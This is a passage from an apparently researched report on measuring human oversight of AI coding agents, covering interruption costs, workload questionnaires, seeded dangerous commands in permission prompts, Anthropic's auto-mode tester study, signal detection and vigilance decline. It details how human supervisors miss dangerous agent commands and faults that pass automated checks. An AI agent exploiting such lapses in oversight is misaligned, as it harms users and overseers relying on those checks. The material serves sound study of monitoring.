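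These shares were measured with the tools of early 2025. One developer said he never waited more than about 20 seconds, whereas agents now run for much longer and people often do something else in the meantime. The projects were also large and mature, and their maintainers knew them unusually well, so AI had less to add. The categories are still worth copying, but the percentages are not a guide to the burden of supervising agents today.

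### What METR has found since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the method. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect, but both estimates are speedups, whereas the first trial found a 19% slowdown (margin of error from 2% to 39%).

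METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the study lacked some of the people and tasks that would have shown it. Some developers refused to join if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks he was assigned to do without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

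The more important problem for measuring supervision was that developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. If a developer starts two agents at nine, switches between them and finishes both tasks at ten, recording an hour for each task counts the same hour twice. To split the hour between the tasks, the developer would have to remember dozens of short visits and add them up. METR's rule of counting each window of time once avoids the double counting, but it gives the person's total time and not the time spent on each task.

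Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking about speed and value separately. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast, but the median answers to three differently worded questions about the value of that work were only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for extras, such as a dashboard for their data, that would have taken days by hand but don't matter much. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the medians may not represent technical workers in general. It is safer to conclude that even careful respondents answer questions about speed and value differently.

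METR's newest design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Each participant had eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The design would suit a study of oversight burden well because it holds the task fixed and budgets human hours. Such a study would also need to break those hours down into instructing, watching and reviewing, since a better model could save time on any of them.

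### What an interruption costs

An agent's question also takes up the supervisor's time after they have answered it. Someone who was writing a budget when the question arrived has to find their place again. Psychologists call the first part of this delay, from the end of the interruption to the first action on the earlier task, the resumption lag.

Altmann and Trafton, in *Task Interruption*, measured how long people take to resume a task after an interruption. They had 96 students play a planning game in which they equipped tanks with limited fuel and ammunition and sent them against targets. Ten times in each 20-minute block, the software switched the students to a simulated radar screen, where they classified objects as friendly or hostile for 30 to 45 seconds. Their first move after returning to the game took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with a normal gap of 1.9 seconds between moves,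 so the interruption added about two seconds. Subtracting the normal pause matters even more in office work, where people often go a minute without touching the keyboard.

The experiment also tested whether advance warning helps, using an alert two, four, six or eight seconds before each switch. During the warning, the game either stayed visible or disappeared. Students who could still see the game resumed reliably faster than those who couldn't, but only when they had eight seconds. Even that difference seems to have arisen because students with a blank screen got slower, not because the others got faster. The result is therefore weak evidence for adding a countdown to an agent's questions.

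In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis ran three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute and found that people took longer to resume their original task after longer and more demanding interruptions. This suggests that people should resume work faster after answering a yes-or-no permission prompt than after answering a question about which database design to use. A study of agents should record the time spent answering separately from the time taken to resume work.

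Interruptions probably disrupt a developer or an analyst more than laboratory games suggest. The first action after an interruption is also an incomplete sign of recovery, because a person can click on the right document within four seconds and still need several minutes to remember the argument they were making.

Field studies give much larger figures, but they measure the whole time until people return to a task. For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz logged the computers of 27 people for two weeks to see what they did after email and instant-message alerts. People who switched away spent nearly ten minutes on the diversion, then another ten to fifteen before they returned to focused work on the original task. They often opened several other programs in the meantime. Some of that time was surely lost, but some went to other necessary work,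 and a log of open windows doesn't show how much went to each.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

The figure of 23 minutes, which productivity articles often cite as the time people need to recover from an interruption, measures time away from the interrupted task. It comes from Gloria Mark, who studies attention at work. In a 2006 interview with Gallup, she said that people resumed most interrupted work the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and that they typically worked on two other tasks in between. A field study of 24 office workers that Mark published with Victor González and Justin Harris in 2005 found a similar average time away, about 25 minutes. Someone who takes a call, answers two emails and then goes back to a spreadsheet may have worked productively the whole time.

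Writers also credit the number to *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), by Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke, but that paper doesn't contain it. The paper reports a laboratory experiment with a rather different result.

An invented example shows how much recovery time can add to the time spent answering questions. Suppose agents ask a supervisor 30 questions a day and each takes 20 seconds to answer, for a total of ten minutes. The table adds recovery time, first for questions that arrive one at a time and then for the same questions in five batches of six.

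| Recovery after each interruption | 30 separate questions | 5 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 11 minutes | about 10 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 70 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 23 minutes | 700 minutes | 125 minutes |

If recovery takes two minutes, answering takes only a seventh of the total time and batching saves 50 minutes a day. Batching saves almost nothing if recovery takes two seconds. The bottom row totals more than eleven and a half hours, which is longer than most people's working day, so recovery can't take 23 minutes after every question.

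The batch column is based on the optimistic assumption that six questions in a row disrupt other work no more than one does. If recovery from a batch took four minutes instead of two, the middle total would be 30 minutes. Batching also leaves agents waiting for answers. It still looks worthwhile for questions that aren't urgent, but a team should measure its own recovery time before promising a saving of 50 minutes a day.

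One way to measure how long supervisors take to return to an earlier task after an agent interrupts them is to record when they last acted on that task, when the agent's question arrived, when they answered it, and when they next acted on the task. The time between answering and resuming, minus the person's normal pause between actions, is the added lag. This misses any slower work after the first action. A stronger test would deliver questions immediately on some randomly chosen days and in batches on the others, then compare how much of the other work gets done.

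### When people speed up to compensate

The 2008 experiment shows the risk of relying on such output measures alone. Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 students to answer a set of emails as if they worked in a personnel department. Some worked undisturbed, while others also had to answer questions by phone and instant message. The interrupted students finished the emails in about 20 minutes, compared with 23 for the others, and made no more mistakes. But they wrote shorter replies and reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

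On a timesheet, those interruptions would look harmless or even helpful, because the students compensated by working faster. A short session can't show whether they could have kept that up for a whole day. Time records can also miss a drop in effort. In METR's 2025 trial, tasks took longer with AI, but some developers said the work felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

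The best-known measure of effort is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988 after developing it for work such as flying aircraft. Straight after a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales:

- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding and remembering it took
- physical demand: how much bodily activity it took
- temporal demand: how rushed the pace felt
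- performance: how well the person thinks they did, where 0 is perfect and 100 is failure
- effort: how hard they had to work to reach that result
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt

The full version then gives each scale a weight. The person looks at all 15 pairs of scales and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they picked it, so the weights run from 0 to 5 and add up to 15. The final score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

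The table shows invented ratings from a developer who has just reviewed a large code change.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 975 |

The weighted score is 975 ÷ 15, or 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here is 300 ÷ 6, or 50. The scores differ mostly because the plain average gives physical demand a sixth of the weight, even though reviewing code involves hardly any. Scores from the two methods can't be compared directly, and a paper that reports a score without the scoring method isn't much use.

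For supervision, the six separate ratings are often more informative than the total. High temporal demand suggests that agents are producing work faster than the person can check it. High frustration with low mental demand might mean too many trivial permission prompts. Collecting separate ratings for activities such as answering questions and reviewing code also helps, because a single rating for the whole day would combine a demanding hour of review with a long wait.

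The scores have no fixed unit. One person's 60 may be another's 40, so it is better to compare the same person under two arrangements than to compare two people. Ratings also depend on memory, so they become less accurate if people fill in the form at the end of the week.

The performance scale is especially weak for this purpose because it records how well supervisors think they did. Someone who doesn't notice a dangerous command may rate their performance as nearly perfect and their effort as low, so a team should read the scores alongside its results from seeded errors.

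### Secondary tasks and bodily signals

Researchers can measure mental effort with a secondary task instead of asking people how hard they are working. While supervising an agent, the person presses a button whenever a tone sounds, say every few seconds. If supervising takes most of their attention, they respond more slowly or miss the tone. Researchers who study drivers use similar tests to estimate how much attention a phone call or a navigation screen takes.

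Asking supervisors to press a button whenever they hear a tone gives results that are easy to score and hard to fake, but the test adds to their burden. A tone every few seconds interrupts them repeatedly, which is a problem in a study of interruption. People can also favor the button over the agent, so researchers have to check that the main work hasn't suffered. Quick responses show that a person has attention to spare but not how they use it, because a supervisor who has stopped reading the agent's output will also respond quickly. The method suits a short laboratory comparison of two review screens better than a week of ordinary work.

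Measuring bodily signals doesn't require the person to do anything extra. Pupils tend to widen during hard thinking, and the variation in time between heartbeats tends to shrink. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up changes in brain activity, and eye trackers can show whether somebody looked at a warning. Unlike a questionnaire at the end, these measures can track effort from second to second.

These signals also respond to many things besides mental effort. Pupils widen in a dim room or when the screen changes from a bright page to a dark one. Heart measurements change with posture, caffeine, talking and worry, and an alarming command may speed up the pulse of someone who is barely thinking about it. Each person needs their own baseline, and the researcher has to keep light and movement steady, which is difficult in an office. Gaze is probably the most useful signal for supervision because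 it can at least show which text a person never looked at, though looking at a line doesn't guarantee understanding it. Most teams should start with the questionnaire and add sensors only if they need to know when effort peaks.

### The "AI brain fry" survey

The most widely reported figures on the mental strain of using AI come from surveys. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Harvard Business Review*, draws on a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI, ran the study. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said "yes" when asked whether they had ever experienced "brain fry".

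HRD's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond what a person can mentally cope with. Someone who has never supervised an agent but spent a long afternoon rewriting text with a chatbot could truthfully report having it, and so could someone who felt this way once, a year ago. The 14% is therefore not an estimate of how many supervisors are overloaded at any given time. Respondents also have to identify the cause of their tiredness, which is much harder than noticing that they are tired.

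The rates by occupation don't closely match agent use. ITPro reports 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources, 18% in software development, 16% in IT and around 9% among managers and leaders. If supervising agents were the main cause, software developers, who adopted agents early, would probably have the highest rate. They may manage the strain better, or the question may mostly reflect strain from other uses of AI. Small numbers of respondents in some occupations could also have distorted the percentages.

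*Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, links high oversight of AI with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. The direction is plausible, but these are correlations in a single survey. Bedard told Axios that the team had seen brain fry in people whom others regarded as "really high performers". Such people may well have had heavier workloads before they had any agents. Following the same workers before and after they start supervising agents would help separate the effect of supervision from that of existing workload.

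### The "botsitting" survey

The Work AI Institute, the software company Glean's research center, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do their jobs mainly on computers. Of these, 3,000 were in the United States and 1,500 each were in Britain and Australia. HR Dive dates the survey to December and January. According to beSpacific's *The Work AI Index 2026*, 87% said they used AI at work, and they estimated that it saved them 11 hours a week. The report calls the hidden work of looking after AI "botsitting".

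The 11 hours are an estimate, like the 20% speedup that METR's developers thought they had achieved, because each respondent had to imagine a week without AI and subtract. *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken*, by Newport, summarizes an interview in which Rebecca Hinds, who heads the institute, said that workers don't count all the time they spend waiting for agents, or the effort of switching between AI tools. Only 13% of respondents reported any improvement in their company's performance. This suggests that the savings may not be real, but it doesn't prove this, because most employees can't easily judge how their whole company is doing.

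Botsitting also needs a more precise definition before anyone can record the hours spent on it. Newport uses the word for waiting while agents finish their tasks, but the report's phrase "hidden human labor" seems to cover more. HR Dive reports that people who spent at least 40% of their time on botsitting were 73% more likely than their peers to be actively looking for another job. If they work a 40-hour week, 40% is 16 hours, more than the 11 that AI was supposed to save. The link with job hunting might equally mean that unhappy employees notice and resent this work more, or that companies with badly organized AI tools are unpleasant places to work for other reasons.

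Glean has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells software that connects AI tools to a company's internal information. In the headline of its press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), Glean blames "lack of context" for eating up the gains. The answers may still be accurate, but this diagnosis deserves more caution than the raw responses. A cheaper and more reliable survey would ask people how many minutes they spent yesterday on waiting, checking and fixing, with a separate question for each, and would compare a sample of the answers with logs from the same day.

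## Testing whether people still catch dangerous actions

The most direct way to test whether supervisors notice a dangerous command is to show them one and record what they do. Timesheets and workload questionnaires don't measure this. Permission prompts suit this test because each one requires a single decision, which the log records.

### Why the approval rate isn't enough

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users as a sign that many click through prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but users who review each prompt carefully could also approve 97% of them.

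Suppose two supervisors are each asked to approve 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and each refuses 30. One refuses all ten dangerous commands and 20 harmless ones that looked odd. The other refuses 30 harmless commands that seemed slow or unnecessary and approves all ten dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a detection rate of 100% and the second has a detection rate of zero. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of commands.

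The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so people do push back on an agent. Fatigue is one possible reason why they reject only 3% of permission prompts, since a prompt may be the fortieth that afternoon. But the gap could also arise because plans are written in ordinary sentences, or because a developer may reject a plan just to get a different design, while often having no reason to want a different command.

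Another reason may be that prompts are hard to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In that study, uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 problem reports, and users turning prompts off contributed to 80.

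In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both. Because the survey asked about habits, it can't show how many dangerous commands developers approved.

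### Planting dangerous commands

In a seeded-error test, the software replaces the text of a few permission prompts with commands that the supervisor should refuse. A hospital study is a good model for doing this during real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a breast-screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were planted, and none reported spotting one.

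The researchers kept the planted cases harmless by giving them fictitious names and blocking them from official reports. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal result, they learned at that point that the case was a test. A test of permission prompts needs similar protection:

- The planted command must never run, whatever the supervisor answers. The software should then show the agent's real request, because the supervisor hasn't seen it yet.
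- The command should do no damage even if somebody copies it into another window. It can name a decoy folder, or a server address that leads nowhere.
- Supervisors should agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing the dates. Somebody in the security team should know them, because an alert supervisor may report an attack.

The planted commands should be rare, since people search differently when they expect to find something. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cancers among the mammograms only from about 0.3% to 1%. If 20 developers each see 50 prompts per day, planting one command in every hundred prompts gives 100 planted commands in ten working days. If the developers refuse 20 of them, the detection rate is 20%, with a margin of error from about 13% to 29%. Four refusals out of 20 planted commands would give the same rate, but with a margin from 8% to 42%. Each developer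 sees only about five planted commands, which is too few to compare individuals, so the test can only measure the team's detection rate.

To test for review fatigue, the team should choose at random beforehand where to plant commands, with some among the first ten prompts of a session and others after the fiftieth. Each developer should get both, on different days. The comparison should include only sessions that went past 50 prompts, because people may behave differently in short sessions for reasons unrelated to fatigue. The team would need about 105 early and 105 late planted commands to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in refusals from 17% to 5%.

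A few experienced developers should also review the same commands without time pressure, knowing that some are dangerous. If they catch 90% and working supervisors catch 20%, the supervisors probably aren't paying enough attention. If the developers catch only 25%, the prompt doesn't give people enough information to recognize the danger, and telling supervisors to concentrate won't fix that.

The result covers only actions that trigger a prompt. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If half of an agent's dangerous actions never trigger a prompt, a supervisor who refuses 60% of the dangerous actions they are asked about stops only 30% of all dangerous actions.

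### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest published test of this kind appeared in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was being tested. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run even if approved.

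Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error from about 12% to 16%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
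|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, or 943 commands. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the commands that auto mode missed also looked less alarming to people. Teams that expect a person to catch what an automated check misses should test that person on those commands.

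Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, so the details matter. It hasn't published the commands or said who chose them, and a set that resembled the commands auto mode learned to block would favor auto mode. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions, which matters because a useless check that blocked everything would score 100% on this test. Even so, a different choice of commands would have to change the results enormously to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

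The low score for people is harder to apply to ordinary work. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and had little reason to worry about a deleted folder if they believed the environment was disposable. Developers may guard their own files more carefully. But people often take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them, and these commands were clearly dangerous, while real dangers are often more ambiguous. The detection rate among working developers could be higher or lower than 13.6%, and only a test during their normal work would show which.

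The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Someone who approves everything quickly will get through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads each one, so the later group may have included more careless testers from the start. Placing the command at random would reduce this problem if every tester reached it, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the positions or how many testers were in each group. Psychologists have found declines in other monitoring jobs, so some decline seems likely here, but its size is uncertain.

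### Measuring sensitivity and the criterion

Supervisors can miss more dangerous commands because they have become worse at recognizing them or because they have become more reluctant to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to the monitoring of AI systems, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for checking AI-assisted work. For permission prompts, the method needs two rates:

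- the hit rate, *H*, is the share of dangerous commands that the supervisor refuses, which is the same as the detection rate
- the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of safe commands that the supervisor refuses

Two formulas turn these rates into measures of sensitivity, *d′*, and the criterion, *c*:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A supervisor who can't tell safe commands from dangerous ones has a *d′* of zero, and *d′* rises as the supervisor gets better at telling them apart. A supervisor with a higher *c* needs stronger evidence before refusing, and so is readier to approve.

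Here are invented figures for one supervisor at the start and end of a day.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Late afternoon | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.48 | 1.58 |

The detection rate falls by two thirds mainly because the supervisor has become much more willing to approve commands. They can still tell safe commands from dangerous ones almost as well as before, so they mainly need a reason to refuse more often. A clearer prompt would help a supervisor who had trouble telling the two apart.

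Approving more readily isn't always a mistake. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 commands are dangerous. At the morning rates, the supervisor would miss 40 of them and wrongly refuse 9,990 safe commands, compared with 80 and 999 at the afternoon rates. If each wrong refusal wastes one minute, the afternoon habits save 8,991 minutes but let through 40 more dangerous commands. That is worthwhile if the average miss takes less than about 225 minutes to fix, but not if a miss wipes out a customer database.

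*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the general rule for the best threshold:

β* = [P(safe) ÷ P(dangerous)] × [(*V*<sub>CR</sub> + *C*<sub>FA</sub>) ÷ (*V*<sub>H</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>)]

The supervisor should refuse a command when the evidence is at least β* times as likely if the command is dangerous as if it is safe. *V*<sub>CR</sub> and *V*<sub>H</sub> are the values of correctly approving a safe command and correctly refusing a dangerous one, and *C*<sub>FA</sub> and *C*<sub>M</sub> are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The threshold rises as dangerous commands become rarer and falls as the cost of a miss grows. If we ignore the two values, and one command in a thousand is dangerous, a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm puts β* at about 1. The supervisor should then refuse whenever the evidence is more likely if the command is dangerous than if it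 is safe.

In a small test, a rate can easily be exactly 0 or 1, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of commands before each rate is calculated. Suppose a supervisor refuses none of five dangerous commands and two of 200 safe ones. The corrected rates are 0.5 ÷ 6 and 2.5 ÷ 201, which give a *d′* of 0.86, even though the supervisor caught nothing. Catching one of the five would raise it to 1.57, so five planted commands are far too few to measure one person's sensitivity.

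Anthropic published its testers' hit rate but not their false-alarm rate, so these formulas can't show why the hit rate fell in longer sessions. If testers refused 3% of safe commands early on, as Claude Code users do with prompts in general, their early *d′* was about 0.93. If their false-alarm rate later dropped to 0.5%, *d′* would have stayed about the same, meaning they had become less willing to refuse but no worse at recognizing danger. If their false-alarm rate stayed at 3%, they had become worse at recognizing danger.

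### Long watches

Research on declining attention began with British airborne radar crews in the Second World War, who missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with the Clock Test, in which people watched a moving pointer for an occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of such experiments, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

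Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the subject, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. Asking developers to read every prompt carefully may not help much either.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Studies up to the 1970s mostly found that people became more reluctant to report signals, partly because they learned how rare signals were. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell too. Critics have since argued that some of this loss is an illusion. When people already make almost no false alarms, growing more reluctant to report signals can lower only their hit rate, so their calculated sensitivity falls. Lapses of attention can also lower calculated sensitivity,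 because people who have stopped looking miss signals however willing they are to report them.

Permission prompts can create the same illusion, because supervisors seldom refuse safe commands. An experiment by Thomson and colleagues (2016) suggests a way to reduce it. Participants had to spot the names of four-legged animals, and one group also saw lures, the names of animals without four legs. When the researchers compared responses to targets with responses to lures alone, participants had become less willing to respond but no worse at telling the two apart. A test of permission prompts could include harmless commands that look alarming, such as one that deletes a folder of temporary files, and compare how often supervisors refuse these and dangerous commands.

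The comparison with radar is weaker for a permission prompt, which stays open until someone answers it, because Mackworth's signal vanished if nobody noticed it. His results apply more directly to a supervisor who watches an agent's output scroll past.

### Rare dangers

Research on rare targets is closer to approving prompts, because people can look at each item for as long as they like and must answer before moving on. They still miss more targets when targets are rare. In the breast-screening study, the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers during their normal work. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of them cancers, in a laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed.

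False alarms were also less common in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, but that difference could be due to chance. Putting the rates into the formulas gives a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists seem to have needed more evidence when cancer was rare. Sensitivity was lower in the clinic, about 1.37 compared with 1.79. These are rough figures from a small number of cases, and the settings differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

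A much larger dataset comes from a mobile game in which players search X-ray images of luggage. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs found that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players had nothing at stake, but the effect was in the same direction as in the hospital result. However, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that the effect depends on feedback, and they note that an earlier experiment with a simple sorting task had found the opposite.

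A test that makes one prompt in five dangerous will therefore probably overstate how well supervisors catch dangerous actions in ordinary work, where they may be hundreds of times rarer. Anthropic's test included only one dangerous command per session, which was a strength in this respect, though it made the comparison between early and late prompts harder to interpret.

### Divided attention

Supervisors often do other work while an agent runs. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of people working with automated systems and found that complacency, or insufficient checking, occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. A developer who approves commands while writing an email is dividing their attention this way. Not checking closely can also be a reasonable use of time if the agent is nearly always right, which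 makes the habit hard to break.

A seeded-error test should therefore take place while people do their usual mix of work. A laboratory test in which they only watch one agent may measure more attention than they normally give. If the team records what else was on the screen when each planted prompt appeared, it can compare detection rates with and without competing work.

Some ways of reviewing may help people look more closely. In Wu's survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines of code an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. But these developers may be more careful people in general. A team could test whether the way of reviewing makes the difference by showing a command's expected effect, such as the list of files it would delete, in a random half of the planted prompts.

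### When the test changes the supervisor

Airports have planted fake threats in screeners' routine work for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that many airports project prerecorded images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. Screeners get feedback, and managers can measure their performance. Screeners also see threats more often, which should help them find real ones.

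That benefit complicates the measurement. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after the student answered. With these added displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary ones.

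In a later experiment, the students had to look for either a T or an O. They improved mainly on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Further tests suggested that planting worked because it made the targets seem more common, and that feedback alone didn't explain the improvement. A team that often plants file deletions may therefore make its supervisors better at noticing deletions but not stolen passwords. Its detection rate would then overstate how well they catch the dangers it never plants.

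It is also unclear whether planting errors protects people better than other uses of their time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cancers to a reader's cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case. An equivalent study for agents would compare planting commands for one supervisor with asking a second supervisor to approve the agent's riskiest commands.

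Teams that want to measure how carefully people normally check commands should plant few dangerous ones, vary them and hold feedback until the end of the test. Teams that want to train supervisors should plant more and explain each miss immediately. A team can check how much the test itself changes behavior by planting one command per 200 prompts in some randomly chosen weeks and one per 20 in others. If people catch a much higher share of the planted commands in the weeks with more of them, the lower detection rate is the better estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands outside a test.

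## Measuring the cost of reviewing finished work

A permission prompt concerns one command, but a finished piece of work can have a fault anywhere in it. The reviewer decides what to test and how long to look, and the log may record only the final approval.

Four measures cover most of the time and effort that reviewing takes. Minutes per result is the time a person spends reading and testing a piece of finished work, including work they then reject. Rounds of correction is the number of times they send a piece of work back. Rework after acceptance is the time people later spend undoing or repairing approved work. Minutes per fault caught is the total reviewing time divided by the number of faults found, so it includes time spent on work without faults.

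Minutes per fault caught can fall when reviewers get worse, so it is an unreliable measure of efficiency. In an invented example, two teams each review 100 results that contain 25 faults.

| | Careful team | Quick team |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent reviewing | 1,000 | 400 |
| Faults caught | 20 | 10 |
| Minutes per fault caught | 50 | 40 |
| Rework, at 60 minutes per missed fault | 300 | 900 |
| Total minutes | 1,300 | 1,300 |

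The quick team spends less time per fault but misses three times as many. If a missed fault takes an hour to repair, both teams spend the same total time, and if it takes longer, the careful team spends less. A team that doesn't track rework can't tell which case applies to it.

The figure also gets worse as agents improve. If the 100 results contained five faults instead of 25 and the careful team caught four, the team would spend 250 minutes per fault caught, even though its reviewers were as good as before.

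### Faults that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded both time and fault detection in one experiment. Its 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants could submit a solution only after it passed automated checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent fault that the checks missed in two others, and visibly failed the checks in the remaining two.

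Participants readily noticed the visible failures but resolved only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught the fault, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the work is correct.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but in 23 of those they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and refunds, and its code ignored the refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not have. In 35 cases, participants produced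 evidence that revealed the fault, but in five of these they didn't see what it meant, and in four more they recognized the fault but failed to fix it. To measure review, it is therefore more useful to record which requirement each test covered than to count the tests.

Success rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. The groups at either end had only six and seven people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

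Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing signals. Neither device's data reliably predicted whether someone would catch a fault. Participants overall fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute when they caught a fault than when they missed one, but the 16 who caught one silent fault and missed the other showed the opposite pattern.

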